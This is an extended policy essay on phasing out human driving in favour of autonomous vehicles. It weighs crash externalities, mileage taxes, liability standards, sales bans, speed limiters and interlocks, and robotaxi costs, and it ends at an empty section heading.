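These estimates measure the effect of adding any car to traffic, so AVs impose a cost too. If an AV is involved in 82% fewer collisions, it probably imposes about a fifth of the cost of a human-driven car. A Californian who switched to one would then save other motorists about $1,400 to $2,650 a year in 1996 dollars, or about twice that in today's dollars. In North Dakota, the saving would be almost nothing, so a single national rate would be a poor policy.

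Newer evidence from trucking supports the idea that vehicles raise costs even for people they don't hit. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu, in *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, found that each additional truck raises the risk of a truck crash, and the risk of cars hitting one another at an even higher rate. They attribute 2% of car-on-car collisions to trucks. One truck driving in a zip code for a year adds 48 cents to the annual premium of each new insurance customer there, which adds up over thousands of customers. An AV that stops in the wrong place can also raise costs for people it doesn't hit, as happened when the pickup fell from the San Francisco freeway.

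Some older estimates are much lower. Parry, in *Comparing Alternative Policies to Reduce Traffic Accidents*, put the external cost of crashes at 2.2 to 6.6 cents a mile. He found that the cost varied greatly with the driver's age but only moderately with the type of vehicle, and estimated that a mileage tax reflecting both would be worth $9.4 billion a year. His estimate dates from the early 2000s, and the official value of preventing a death has risen by more than half since 2012, so current values would give a higher range.

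Marginal Revolution's *Should Californians walk more?* (2006) raises a good objection to Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, that driving also benefits others. When you drive to a shop or a friend's house, the people there gain something you aren't paid for. This may be a reason to tax travel less, but it is a weak argument against taxing human driving more than AV travel, because the shop or friend gets the visit either way.

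Congestion is a bigger problem for anyone who wants taxes to favour AVs. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) uses estimates from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, that an extra car on London's main roads costs other people 81 pence per kilometre in delay and 3 pence in crashes, air pollution, noise and road wear combined. A robotaxi that drives a mile empty for every mile it carries someone could therefore cause £1.30 of extra delay per passenger mile, far more than its safety advantage is worth. A tax that counted every external cost might favour the human driver on busy London roads, unless the robotaxi drove its empty miles on quiet streets.

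### What drivers already pay

Drivers already pay for some of the harm they do, through damages and insurance premiums, so a tax should not charge them for it again. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Costs of Road Traffic Accidents* (2023) is useful here because it compares the cost of crashes with the charges motorists already pay to ACC, the state injury insurer.

Subtracting insurance payments would barely lower the tax for deaths in the United States. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure or kill. Even if insurers paid $1 million for every death, they would cover about 7% of the official value of a life, and the tax would fall only from 6.9 to 6.4 cents a mile. Insurers do pay for most car repairs and many hospital bills, so a tax that included those should count only the unpaid part. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic cite an Urban Institute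 estimate that crashes cost more than $350 billion a year, while insurance covered about $100 billion.

Insurance also does a poor job of discouraging extra miles, because another trip adds almost nothing to a premium the driver has already paid. According to Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, State Farm, then the largest US insurer, gave a 15% discount to customers who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year. Those customers averaged about 3,600 miles, 72% less than the 13,000 averaged by everyone else.

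Ordinary liability has a further weakness, which the law professor Shavell (2019) illustrates in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* with a crash in which two people each lose $25,000. If each must compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each still bears a $25,000 loss. That is the same loss each would bear with no liability at all, and only half of the crash's $50,000 cost to society.

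Shavell's remedy is to make each of them pay the $25,000 to the state. Neither gets compensation from the other, so each bears the full $50,000 and has the right incentive to buy a safer vehicle and travel less. This is a corrective tax that people pay only when they crash. His model assumes that everyone rides in AVs, but the arithmetic is the same for any two cars. Injured people would have to rely on their own insurance.

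Shavell's scheme makes less sense when a car hits a pedestrian and only the pedestrian is hurt. A driver who must fully compensate the pedestrian already bears the whole cost of the crash, and the money goes to someone who needs it.

A mileage tax is one of several ways to charge for driving. Fuel tax is easy to collect, but drivers of electric cars don't pay it, and a careful driver pays as much as a reckless one with the same car. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic think a tax on insurance premiums would be the most efficient, because insurers already charge risky drivers more. In California the tax would have to be roughly 200% to 400%, and they doubt Americans would accept it. They suggest requiring insurers to charge by the mile instead, so that the average driver would pay about the same and could save money by driving less. Edlin had earlier put the benefit at $12.7 billion a year, using a lower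 estimate of the harm. Insurers have little reason to charge by the mile on their own, because they would bear the full cost of tracking mileage while rivals shared the savings from fewer crashes. Odometer readings are enough to track mileage, so the state need not know where anyone went.

### Will insurance price people out of driving?

Many people expect the market to end human driving without a new law. Sparrow and Howard predict that AVs will be cheaper to insure, that hire companies will prefer cars without steering wheels, and that owners who give up the option of driving will get cheaper policies. They say the number of cars people can drive may fall rapidly even if driving stays legal. In the comments on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, one reader predicted that insuring a human-driven car for daily use would eventually become prohibitively expensive because AVs would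 be so much safer. Another replied that insurers base premiums on each customer's own risk, which safer AVs would not raise.

A human driver's own risk should fall as her neighbours switch to automated vehicles (AVs). How far her premium falls depends on whose mistakes her insurer pays for. In most US states, the at-fault driver's insurer pays, so her premium mainly covers crashes she causes. Her neighbours' insurers were already paying for most of the crashes her neighbours caused, so preventing those does little to lower her premium. Her savings come mostly from AVs avoiding some of the crashes she would otherwise cause.

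Two findings on Waymo's safety give a rough idea of how many: other vehicles hit its cars from behind 40% less often, and its software avoided 82% of simulated fatal crashes started by another driver. Suppose 70% of what her insurer pays out comes from collisions with other vehicles. If every other vehicle were an AV and avoided 40% to 82% of those collisions, her insurer's costs would fall by 28% to 57%. Her premium would fall by less, since it also covers the insurer's staff, thefts and storms.

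Other factors would raise premiums for human drivers. Hitting a car covered in sensors is expensive, and a shrinking group of customers has to share the insurer's fixed costs. If careful drivers switch to AVs before reckless ones do, the remaining drivers will cost more to insure on average. If reckless drivers switch first because their premiums are highest, that average will fall.

Switching to an AV also can't save the average owner more than about $1,700 a year on insurance, because that is the average cost of insuring a car. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that comes to 14 cents a mile, enough to influence a commuter choosing her next car but not to make a determined enthusiast stop driving. Premiums are unlikely to stop people from driving unless the law makes human drivers owe more. Legislatures could raise the minimum cover, say to the $1 million that one of The Argument's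 readers mentions, and courts could find drivers liable more often.

### Two lawsuits and a stricter standard of care

Sparrow and Howard describe two kinds of lawsuit that might lead to a ban. In the first, a woman owns a car that can drive itself, takes the wheel anyway and severely injures a man, who sues her, arguing that she was negligent to drive at all. They think he will probably win if he can show that the automated system was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation. Taking the wheel would then carry a serious legal risk, and pressure to outlaw it would grow. This argument depends on the car having an automated system she could have used, so it wouldn't apply to Carl's old car unless a court held that he should have called a taxi.

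In the second lawsuit, a victim, a relative or the government sues the manufacturer for selling a car that a person can drive. Many US courts apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits and a safer design was practical. Sparrow and Howard argue that once automated systems are safer, a car that allows manual control will fail this test. A buyer might sign away her right to sue, but that waiver would not bind a pedestrian she hits.

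Product liability might not force carmakers to stop selling cars that people can drive. Motorcycles are far more dangerous than cars, and courts don't require their makers to sell cars instead. A judge could likewise decide that a car without a steering wheel is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. The risk-utility test also counts benefits, so a jury could give weight to the independence and pleasure of driving.

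Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) argues that liability law should encourage automation because automation will prevent crashes. Courts now ask whether a driver took the care a reasonable person would have taken. Once machines have proved safer, Abbott would have courts ask what a machine would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a woman driving at 40 miles per hour, and she can't stop in time. Today she might not be liable if no reasonable driver could have stopped. Under Abbott's standard, she would be liable if the same car, driven by software, would have stopped in 100 feet.

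The law already holds people to standards they can't meet. This may seem unfair, but a victim's injury is the same whether or not the person who caused it was doing his best. In 1837 an English court held a man to the prudence of an ordinary person rather than judging him by his own limited intelligence. In 1919 an American court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped.

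The proposal makes exceptions for people who had no automated vehicle available, couldn't reasonably afford one, or had some other overriding reason to drive. It also judges the crash rather than the decision to drive. An AV might be ten times safer than a person overall but half as safe on ice. If a woman skidded on black ice through no fault of her own, she would probably owe nothing under the machine's standard, because the AV would probably have skidded too. If the court asked whether she should have been driving at all, as in Sparrow and Howard's first lawsuit, she could lose because AVs are generally safer, even though she was the better driver on that road.

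A standard like this could have nearly the same effect as the tax. If courts applied it consistently and awarded $14.2 million for each death, and if every driver were fully insured, drivers would pay through their premiums for the deaths that a machine would have prevented. Premiums would rise on average by roughly the 7 cents a mile calculated above. Good drivers would pay less than bad ones, unlike under a flat mileage tax, and the money would go to victims' families. But awards are usually much smaller, and a driver with $30,000 of cover and no savings can't pay a large one. The proposal would need a much higher insurance minimum to work.

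One proposal would reduce the liability of AV makers once their cars had proved safer than people. Makers can now be liable for a defect even if they were careful, but under the proposal they would pay only for crashes in which the software drove badly. That would make AVs cheaper and speed up the switch. However, Shavell shows that when makers pay only for falling below a safety standard, they meet the standard and pay nothing. Passengers are then not charged for the remaining danger to others, so they travel too much. Reduced liability might be a sensible way to launch the technology, but there is less reason to keep it once AVs carry most of the traffic.

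### Does a tax sell the right to endanger people?

A tax of $825 a year would let a rich person keep driving past a school while a poorer person had to stop driving. This offends people because permission to endanger children seems like the wrong thing to sell, and because only some people can afford it.

If Bhargava and Berkey are right that human driving becomes wrong once automated vehicles meet certain conditions, paying a tax doesn't excuse it. Few people think the state should sell permits for drunk driving, even at a price that covered the expected harm.

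A tax on human driving would most easily sway the people whose driving is hardest to excuse. If an automated vehicle would serve someone just as well at the same cost, they lose nothing by switching, and even a small tax will persuade them. Most of those who keep driving and pay the tax will be people for whom switching is a real loss, and the argument that driving is wrong is weakest for them. The main exception is people too rich to notice the tax, but the state could scale it to their income, as Finland does with speeding fines.

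The tax can also be understood as a way to share the cost of a permissible risk, rather than as a charge for doing wrong. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that when an AV crashes and nobody is to blame, all AV users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. They reason that users have done nothing blameworthy but have taken part in a practice that puts others at risk. The same reasoning applies to human drivers as long as their driving is permissible, but it can't justify charging someone for a risk she has no right to impose.

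The unfairness to poorer people is easier to fix. A charge of $825 is 2.75% of an income of $30,000 but 0.4% of an income of $200,000. The state could offset this by returning the money in equal shares to everyone, since everyone bears the risk. If the tax applied to all US driving and nobody changed their habits, it would raise about $229 billion, or roughly $670 for each resident. Anyone who drove less than about 9,800 miles a year would get back more than they paid. Carl would pay about $95 for his commute and get $670 back. The blind woman who never drives would get $670 as compensation for the risk from other people's driving. As people switched to AVs, both the payments and the danger would shrink.

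A farm worker who drives 20,000 miles a year would pay $1,375 and lose about $700 overall. She has no AV to switch to, so the tax can't make her travel more safely and should not apply to her. If the state charged only for trips an AV could have made, both the revenue and the payments would be smaller.

A ban would also treat rich and poor unequally. A rich enthusiast could still pay to drive at a race track, while a poor commuter would have to pay for robotaxis. An allowance might be fairer than either a ban or a plain tax. If everyone could drive the first 1,000 miles each year untaxed, someone on a low income could still go for Sunday drives, and the state would lose about $69 a year per driver.

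Equal payments would give the family of someone a driver kills the same $670 as everyone else. A tax can discourage dangerous driving and spread its cost fairly, but people who lose a parent or the use of their legs still need compensation from the driver or an insurer. A state that chose a tax over a ban would therefore also have to keep liability, raise the minimum insurance cover, and reduce the tax by whatever drivers were already paying their victims.

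## Phasing out human driving by sales, place and driver

A tax leaves each driver to decide whether to keep driving. A legislature that wants to decide for them can avoid a sudden ban by starting with new cars, certain places or certain drivers. Where it starts determines who gives up driving first and how soon deaths fall.

### Banning new cars that people can drive

Sparrow and Howard doubt that any government could win support for an outright ban, because many drivers are attached to their cars. They think a law requiring every new car to drive itself, with no manual option, is more likely. Bhargava and Berkey defend a similar rule. They would let people keep buying and selling used human-driven cars for a while, and would exempt museum pieces and cars that automated vehicles tow to race tracks on trailers.

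A law phasing out sales of human-driven cars would first affect people who buy new cars, who tend to be better off than other drivers. The average new vehicle in the United States now costs over $51,000 (Rubin, 2026, *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S.*). The law also can't sensibly start until companies sell AVs that go wherever buyers need to go. Robotaxi companies sell rides within limited areas, so if the law started now, a farmer who needed a new truck would have nothing to buy.

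Old cars would stay on the road long after the law took effect. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports just over 16 million new registrations in 2024 in a fleet of 289 million, or about 5.5%. If every new car were automated and human-driven cars lost 5.5% of their share each year, the share left after t years would be:

human-driven share = 0.945ᵗ

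That gives 75% after five years, 51% after twelve and 24% after twenty-five.

Once all new cars are automated, twelve years is a fair estimate of how long it would take for half the fleet to be automated. Americans scrap about 4.5% of their vehicles a year while the fleet grows by about 1%. At those rates, the human-driven share would halve in about twelve years, but the number of human-driven cars would take about fifteen. The switch could go faster because people mostly scrap old cars, and in the early years nearly all the old cars would be human-driven. If people scrapped no automated cars at all, half the fleet would be automated after about ten years.

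Automated vehicles' share of miles would rise sooner than their share of cars, because people drive newer cars more. In Seattle, about 16% of newer vehicles are in use at the busiest times, compared with 11% of all vehicles (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2015, *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles*).

Owners could slow the change by repairing their old cars instead of replacing them. The average American vehicle is now a record 13 years old, a Toyota executive told reporters in December (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). About 22 million vehicles avoided being scrapped between 2015 and 2025 because the scrappage rate was about a fifth lower than before (aftermarket MATTERS, 2026, *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth*). If a sales ban cut scrappage by another fifth, the number of human-driven cars would take about 19 years to halve.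 Other countries might move faster. The average Chinese car is under seven years old, though that is partly because many Chinese households bought their first car recently (Carscoops, 2026, *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old*).

If AVs prevent 80% of road deaths, as earlier sections assumed, a complete switch would save about 29,000 US lives a year. A ban on selling human-driven cars would save about 96,000 lives in its first twelve years, compared with 350,000 if everyone switched at once. Some buyers would choose AVs without a ban, so only part of the 96,000 would be due to the ban.

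Slow turnover makes the starting date important. Putting off the ban by a year delays every later saving by a year, which adds up to about 29,000 more deaths over the whole changeover if nobody would have bought an AV voluntarily. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios for launching AVs and similarly concluded that putting them on the road sooner, so that they improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

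### Subsidies, purchase taxes and buybacks

While AVs still cost more than ordinary cars, Bhargava and Berkey suggest that governments could offer tax credits to people who buy them, tax new human-driven cars, or buy old ones from their owners. They oppose making the change as fast as possible whatever the consequences, because scrapping working cars early means building more new ones, which harms the environment, and the same money might save more lives if governments spent it on other road safety measures.

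A tax credit would probably persuade some buyers. Fagnant and Kockelman cite a 2012 survey in which 37% of people said they would definitely or probably choose self-driving features in their next car, but only 20% did when they were asked to assume the features would cost an extra $3,000. But much of the money would go to people who would have bought an AV anyway, and nearly all of it would go to people who can afford a new car.

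More seriously, a purchase tax on human-driven cars could make the roads more dangerous at first. It raises the price of new ones without making AVs cheaper, so some people will keep an old car that lacks automatic braking and protects its passengers less. A sales ban has the same problem, but the previous section's tax on each mile of human driving does not.

Buybacks deal with old cars directly. Barnard (2026), in *The US Vehicle Fleet Turns Over One Vehicle at a Time*, describes a reader who inherited a 1995 Dodge Ram from his father and plans to keep repairing it until it rusts away. Barnard points out that keeping the Ram makes financial sense because repairs cost hundreds or occasionally thousands of dollars, while a new truck costs $50,000. He is writing about electric pickups, but the point also applies to AVs.

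The previous section valued the danger that 12,000 miles of human driving adds for other people at $825. If the Ram would have run for five more years at 12,000 miles a year, removing it is worth about $4,100 to everyone else. But they get that benefit only if the owner then rides in AVs, and he might spend the money on another old pickup. Paying him in ride credits would help. Buyouts would also be expensive. In 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers programme spent about $2.9 billion to scrap roughly 680,000 vehicles. At that price per vehicle, buying half of today's fleet would cost more than $600 billion.

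### Do the benefits rise faster than adoption?

Bhargava and Berkey compare AVs with vaccines using a forecast in which a fivefold increase in adoption, from 10% to 50%, saves almost nine times as many lives.

The forecast comes from Fagnant and Kockelman, who used adoption partly as a stand-in for time. They assumed that each AV would be 50% safer than a human-driven car at 10% adoption, 75% safer at 50% and 90% safer at 90%, because the technology would improve and more cars would communicate with one another. They also assumed that each AV would travel further than an ordinary car, by 20%, 15% and 10% respectively. A simple formula comes within about 2% of the forecast at all three levels:

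lives saved = 27,100 × p × [1 − (1 − e)(1 + m)]

Here p is the AV share, e is how much safer each AV is per mile, and m is its extra mileage. The table shows what happens if AVs are 90% safer from the start.

| AV share | Original forecast | AVs 90% safer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 9,600 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 21,700 | 21,700 |

The number of lives saved in the right-hand column rises almost linearly, by about 2,400 for each tenth of the fleet. The original forecast rose steeply because Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that early AVs would be mediocre, which Waymo's record already contradicts. They also assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get only half the benefit, whereas Waymo reports larger reductions in crashes involving them than in injury crashes overall.

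The first cars to switch to automation may prevent the most crashes of some types. In the IIHS figures, Waymos had 40% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers when they were the car in front and 91% fewer when they were the car behind. If cars meet at random, an AV and a human driver should therefore have about 35% as many rear-end crashes as two human drivers. Even if AVs never rear-ended each other, automating half the fleet would prevent 58% of rear-end crashes. The first tenth of cars to switch would prevent 13%, and the last tenth only 7%.

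The safety benefit of each additional AV can grow as AVs become more common if they rely on one another. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) modelled cars that share what their sensors detect, so that one car can warn another about something the other can't see. When only equipped cars could receive warnings, most of the safety benefit required a high share of equipped cars. Equipping 25% of cars and letting ordinary cars receive warnings too worked better than equipping 75% to 90% and sending warnings only to those cars. This result supports giving human drivers receivers more than it supports stopping them from driving.

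Simulations of mixed traffic suggest that safety gains may not require near-universal adoption. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), connected AVs cut safety violations at an intersection by 9.3% when they made up 20% of traffic and by 13.0% at 40%. Overall performance levelled off once AVs reached about 60% of traffic. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two reductions may be due to chance.

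Most of the gain in road capacity may come only at high adoption. Fagnant and Kockelman cite an estimate that cars that coordinate their speeds would raise a lane's capacity by 1% at 10% adoption, 21% at 50% and 80% at 90%. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) also found limited gains at partial adoption, because the remaining human drivers drive so differently from one another. But experiments described in *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) suggest that AVs can smooth out stop-and-go waves when they make up only about 5% of traffic, if they are evenly spaced. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) found that the effect depends on speed and on whether AVs travel in clusters. Anyone who wants to relieve congestion therefore has more reason to push for nearly full adoption than someone who only wants fewer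 deaths.

### Banning people from taking the wheel

Sparrow and Howard suggest another law, which would forbid people to drive a car by hand on public roads if it could drive itself. The law would cost the owner very little, since she has already bought the car, and the car's records would show whether a person or the car was driving.

The law also has the odd effect of first restricting people who chose a safer car, while a neighbour with a twenty-year-old pickup may still drive it anywhere. Enthusiasts could keep driving by refusing to buy an AV, so the law might slow adoption. It would, however, relieve carmakers of competitive pressure. Bhargava and Berkey ask them not to offer a manual mode for pleasure, but recognise that once one company does, its rivals will feel pushed to follow.

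A rule requiring owners to use the automated mode would need exceptions for faults and for roads and weather the car can't handle. Without the rule, a sales mandate that allowed a manual mode could lose much of its benefit. If owners drove a fifth of their miles by hand, an 80% reduction in deaths would shrink to 64%.

### Lanes and districts closed to human drivers

Closing a motorway lane to human drivers lets AVs travel close together in convoys, so it is mainly a way to carry more traffic. It may not make human drivers any safer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people in a driving simulator with one of three AV-only lane layouts or none. The layout had no detectable effect on safety margins, near-collisions from behind, speed or travel time. With about 16 people in each group, the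 experiment could have missed a small safety effect, but a small effect would not be enough to justify taking a lane from most drivers.

A city district is a stronger candidate. Robotaxis already work in dense districts, where a driver passes many pedestrians. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so replacing a mile of human driving there would prevent about four times as many. People who love driving could still drive elsewhere.

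Everyone who drives into the district, including commuters from suburbs that no robotaxi serves, would have to leave their cars at the edge and finish the trip by bus or AV. The rule could also push through traffic onto the streets just outside and make them more dangerous. A city can check for this by closing a district for a year, counting injuries on both sides of the boundary, and reopening it if the rule fails. The city would have to let people drive whenever snow or a software fault stopped the AVs.

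### Removing the riskiest drivers first

In an earlier example, one driver in ten had 55% of crashes. If US deaths were that concentrated, moving the riskiest tenth of drivers into AVs would save about 16,000 lives a year, or one for every 1,500 people who had to stop driving. Moving everyone else would save about 13,000, or one for every 16,000 people.

AVs also make losing a licence less harsh. A judge may hesitate to disqualify a driver who would lose her job as a result, but where robotaxis run, the judge could ban her from driving and she could still travel as a passenger.

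The riskiest drivers are hard to identify before they hurt anyone. According to NHTSA, fewer than one in ten drunk drivers in fatal crashes had a recent drunk-driving conviction. Age is easier to check, but it is a crude guide to risk. US drivers aged 16 and 17 have about three times the fatal crash rate per mile of drivers over 20, yet many teenagers drive carefully.

Retesting older drivers has a poor record. When Denmark added a memory test for older people renewing their licences, researchers found no fall in older drivers' fatal crashes, while more older people died walking or cycling. Some had probably switched from driving to walking or cycling, which was more dangerous for them. Robotaxis would be a much better substitute, so retesting might work better now.

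A legislature could also stop issuing licences to anyone born after a certain year. That would affect teenagers first and let current drivers keep their licences. But human driving would take about sixty years to disappear, and an eighteen-year-old in a village without AVs would be stuck while her older brother could still drive.

### How people may take advantage of cautious cars

All of these designs leave human drivers and AVs sharing the road for years. A driver joining a busy road can't normally be sure that the car she cuts in front of will brake, but she can be fairly sure if it is an AV that always avoids a collision when it can. Sparrow and Howard expect people to learn this and cut in front of AVs or refuse to give way to them.

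Human drivers will be more tempted to force their way in front of AVs as AVs spread. If one car in ten is automated, a driver who does this will often meet another person who won't yield, but if nine in ten are, she will nearly always succeed. Driving by hand would then be the faster way to get to work, giving people a reason to keep doing it. The AV's passengers would lose time, and if it braked hard it could be hit from behind.

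A simulator study by Chen and colleagues is slightly reassuring. As automated trucks rose from 20% to 80% of the trucks, the share of following time that drivers spent within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. But keeping a distance behind a truck is different from cutting in front of a small car, and drivers in a simulator have no real reason to hurry.

Banning human drivers wouldn't end the problem, because pedestrians can also learn to step out in front of AVs. Sparrow and Howard see no acceptable way to deter them, since nobody would want a rule under which people who cross in the wrong place should expect to be hit. Drivers are easier to deter. AVs record their surroundings, so police could fine drivers who repeatedly force them to brake, though that would add to the surveillance that worries some opponents of AVs.

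Nyholm and Smids trace the wider conflict between AVs and human drivers to their driving styles. AVs follow the rules strictly, while people bend them and drive just well enough to get where they are going, so neither can easily predict the other. Some engineers have suggested letting AVs break the rules that people break. Nyholm and Smids object that this could mean copying speeding, which is wrong for people too. They would rather explore ways to make people drive more like machines.

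### Making human driving safer

Nyholm and Smids argue that when a much safer way to travel becomes available, the duties of people who don't use it change. Drivers must either switch to AVs or accept extra precautions, such as speed limiters and alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. This is less demanding than Bhargava and Berkey's modest-cost principle, which requires drivers to switch. The difference would disappear if the precautions made human drivers as safe as AVs, but existing ones don't.

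Nyholm and Smids expect people to complain that a speed limiter takes away their freedom. They reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. Others may say that human dignity includes choosing to obey the law. Nyholm and Smids answer that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to obey by choice, and that protecting people's lives also respects their dignity. Both replies are convincing for a limiter that works properly, but one that relied on an outdated map could hold a driver at 30 on a road where 50 was legal, and she would have a fair complaint.

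*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that each of the usual ways of combining human and automated driving has its own drawbacks, and proposes designs that keep people in control while reducing how much the driver does.

Current rules are mild. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or holds the car back, but drivers can override it or switch it off. The European Transport Safety Council, a nonprofit, estimates that the technology could cut deaths by about 20% once every car has it. According to the WHO, each 1% increase in speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%, so a 20% cut would require average speeds to fall by a little over 5%. That seems plausible only if most drivers leave the system on. Since July 2026,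 Virginia judges have been able to order speed limiters for some reckless drivers.

The evidence for interlocks is stronger. Most US states require them for everyone convicted of drunk driving, and IIHS found that such laws cut the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes by 16%. It also estimated that alcohol sensors in every car could save more than 9,000 lives a year. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule requiring such technology in new cars, but the agency missed its 2024 deadline. Accuracy is a serious obstacle. If Americans start their cars 500 million times a day, sensors that wrongly blocked one start in 10,000 would stop sober drivers 50,000 times a day.

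Automatic emergency braking restricts drivers least, because it acts only when a crash is imminent. IIHS found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half and pedestrian crashes by 27%, but does not reduce pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring a stronger version in new cars, originally by September 2029, and expected it to save at least 360 lives a year.

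Rules that cover only new cars spread through the fleet as slowly as a sales ban does. Speed limiters can spread faster because, as Nyholm and Smids note, garages can add them to most old cars at a reasonable cost.

### Lives saved for each restriction

The estimates below use US road deaths in 2024 or 2025 and assume that AVs prevent 80% of the deaths they could affect. The estimate for city districts also assumes that a tenth of the roughly 23,000 urban deaths happen in those districts.

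| Measure | Lives saved a year | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol sensors in every car | Over 9,000 | Driving after drinking |
| Speed limiters in every car | About 7,300 | Speeding |
| AVs for the riskiest tenth of drivers | Up to 16,000 | All driving, for 24 million people |
| Districts closed to human drivers | About 1,800 | Driving in those districts |
| Sales ban, after 5 years | About 7,200 | Buying a new car to drive |
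| Sales ban, once old cars are gone | About 29,000 | All driving on public roads |

Alcohol sensors and speed limiters save the most lives relative to the freedom they take away, because they mainly stop people from doing things that are already illegal. Requiring dangerous drivers to use AVs ranks second, provided that courts choose those drivers by their records rather than their age. Banning human driving in city districts saves fewer lives, but each person gives up only a small part of her driving.

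A sales ban saves the most lives in the end, but it would take about eleven years to match the total saved by limiters if garages could fit them to every existing car at once. The ban would also eventually take driving away from careful people who do little harm.

The milder measures also weaken the case for going further. If sensors cut deaths by 25% and limiters cut the remainder by 20%, human driving would cause 40% fewer deaths. The actual reduction would be smaller, because many drunk drivers also speed. With a 40% reduction, replacing all human drivers with AVs would save about 15,000 lives a year instead of 29,000. A legislature that required both devices should recalculate the benefit of a sales ban before passing one.

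## Cost, system failures, law and public consent

The previous section's estimates of lives saved assume that people who stop driving can afford an automated ride, that the vehicles keep running, and that a law against human driving would survive the courts and the next election. Falling prices may make rides affordable in time, but the other two assumptions depend on how legislators write the law.

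### What a ride costs compared with an old car

Most people affected by a ban already own a car. If it is paid off, its main costs are those counted earlier for Carl's car, about 28 cents a mile for fuel and maintenance and $1,700 a year for insurance. Driving 12,000 miles a year then costs about $5,100, or 42 cents a mile. These figures are for new cars. Because old cars break down more, the table also shows the cost with maintenance at 22 cents a mile, twice AAA's 2025 figure.

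Waymo's average San Francisco fare was $19.69 last winter, and Hubbard reports that its California rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. That suggests a price of about $4.63 a mile. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because the per-kilometre prices Axios published with the fares imply a higher figure.

General Motors expected that removing the driver would cut the cost of a ride from about $3 a mile to about $1, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). The researchers Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez disagreed, because taxis spend about half their time without a passenger and remote staff add to the cost. Their best case for San Francisco was $1.58 a mile, compared with 52 cents a mile for owning a car (Gardner Business Media's *Study*).

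| Travelling 12,000 miles a year | Per mile | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old car, average upkeep | $0.42 | $5,100 |
| Old car, twice the average upkeep | $0.53 | $6,400 |
| Robotaxi, General Motors' forecast | $1.00 | $12,000 |
| Robotaxi, Nunes and Hernandez's best case | $1.58 | $19,000 |
| Waymo at recent California fares | $4.63 | $55,600 |

Nunes and Hernandez's reasons still hold. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles carry no passenger, and its remote staff help a car about four times in every 100 rides. Competition has also done little so far to push fares towards the cost of owning a car. Sherwood News reported that Waymo once charged 30% to 40% more than Uber and Lyft, and that the gap has narrowed partly because Uber and Lyft raised their prices. A company competing with human taxi drivers doesn't need to match the cost of owning an old car.

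The best reply is that the state could subsidise rides. A subsidy could compensate the owner of an old car and still leave society better off once rides cost less than the car's 42 cents a mile plus what society gains when the owner stops driving. That gain includes the reduced danger to other people, worth 7 cents a mile on the tax section's estimate, or up to 24 cents with injuries included. The owner's own safety is worth about 6 cents on the same assumptions. The owner would also be free to read or sleep for the 400 hours it takes to travel 12,000 miles at 30 miles per hour, which adds 17 cents a mile if that freedom is worth $5 an hour. With the car's 42 cents, the total is between 72 and 89 cents a mile. Waymo's fares would have to fall by about four-fifths to reach that range.

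Poorer people tend to have older cars without the latest safety equipment, so they stand to gain the most safety from switching to automated vehicles. Without a subsidy, they would also have the most trouble paying for the switch.

### Places without a service

All of Waymo's commercial services are in metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The California area Waymo reports on has more than tripled, to 6,298 census tracts, though Hubbard sees this more as a statement of intent than a measure of growth. Nobody runs a comparable service in rural areas, where about two-fifths of US road deaths happen.

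Distance makes rural service harder to justify, even on safety grounds. Suppose a robotaxi comes from a town 15 miles away, carries a woman 5 miles and drives 15 miles back, covering 35 miles to replace 5. If it had 18% of the human rate of injury crashes per mile, as Waymo's cars do in cities, the trip would create as much injury risk as 6.3 miles of human driving, which is more than if she had driven herself. Serious crashes would still fall by about two-thirds. AVs would therefore suit the countryside much better if they were based in the village, as household cars or a small shared fleet, but companies don't yet sell them that way.

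O'Malley expects automated buses to help. The driver is the most expensive part of running a bus, so an automated one might serve a village several times an hour and through the night, instead of a handful of times a day. That would help people who can't drive now a lot more than it would help a farmer who lives two miles from the stop and has a trailer to tow. A ban on human driving would have to exempt such places until they had an adequate service.

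### When a whole fleet stops

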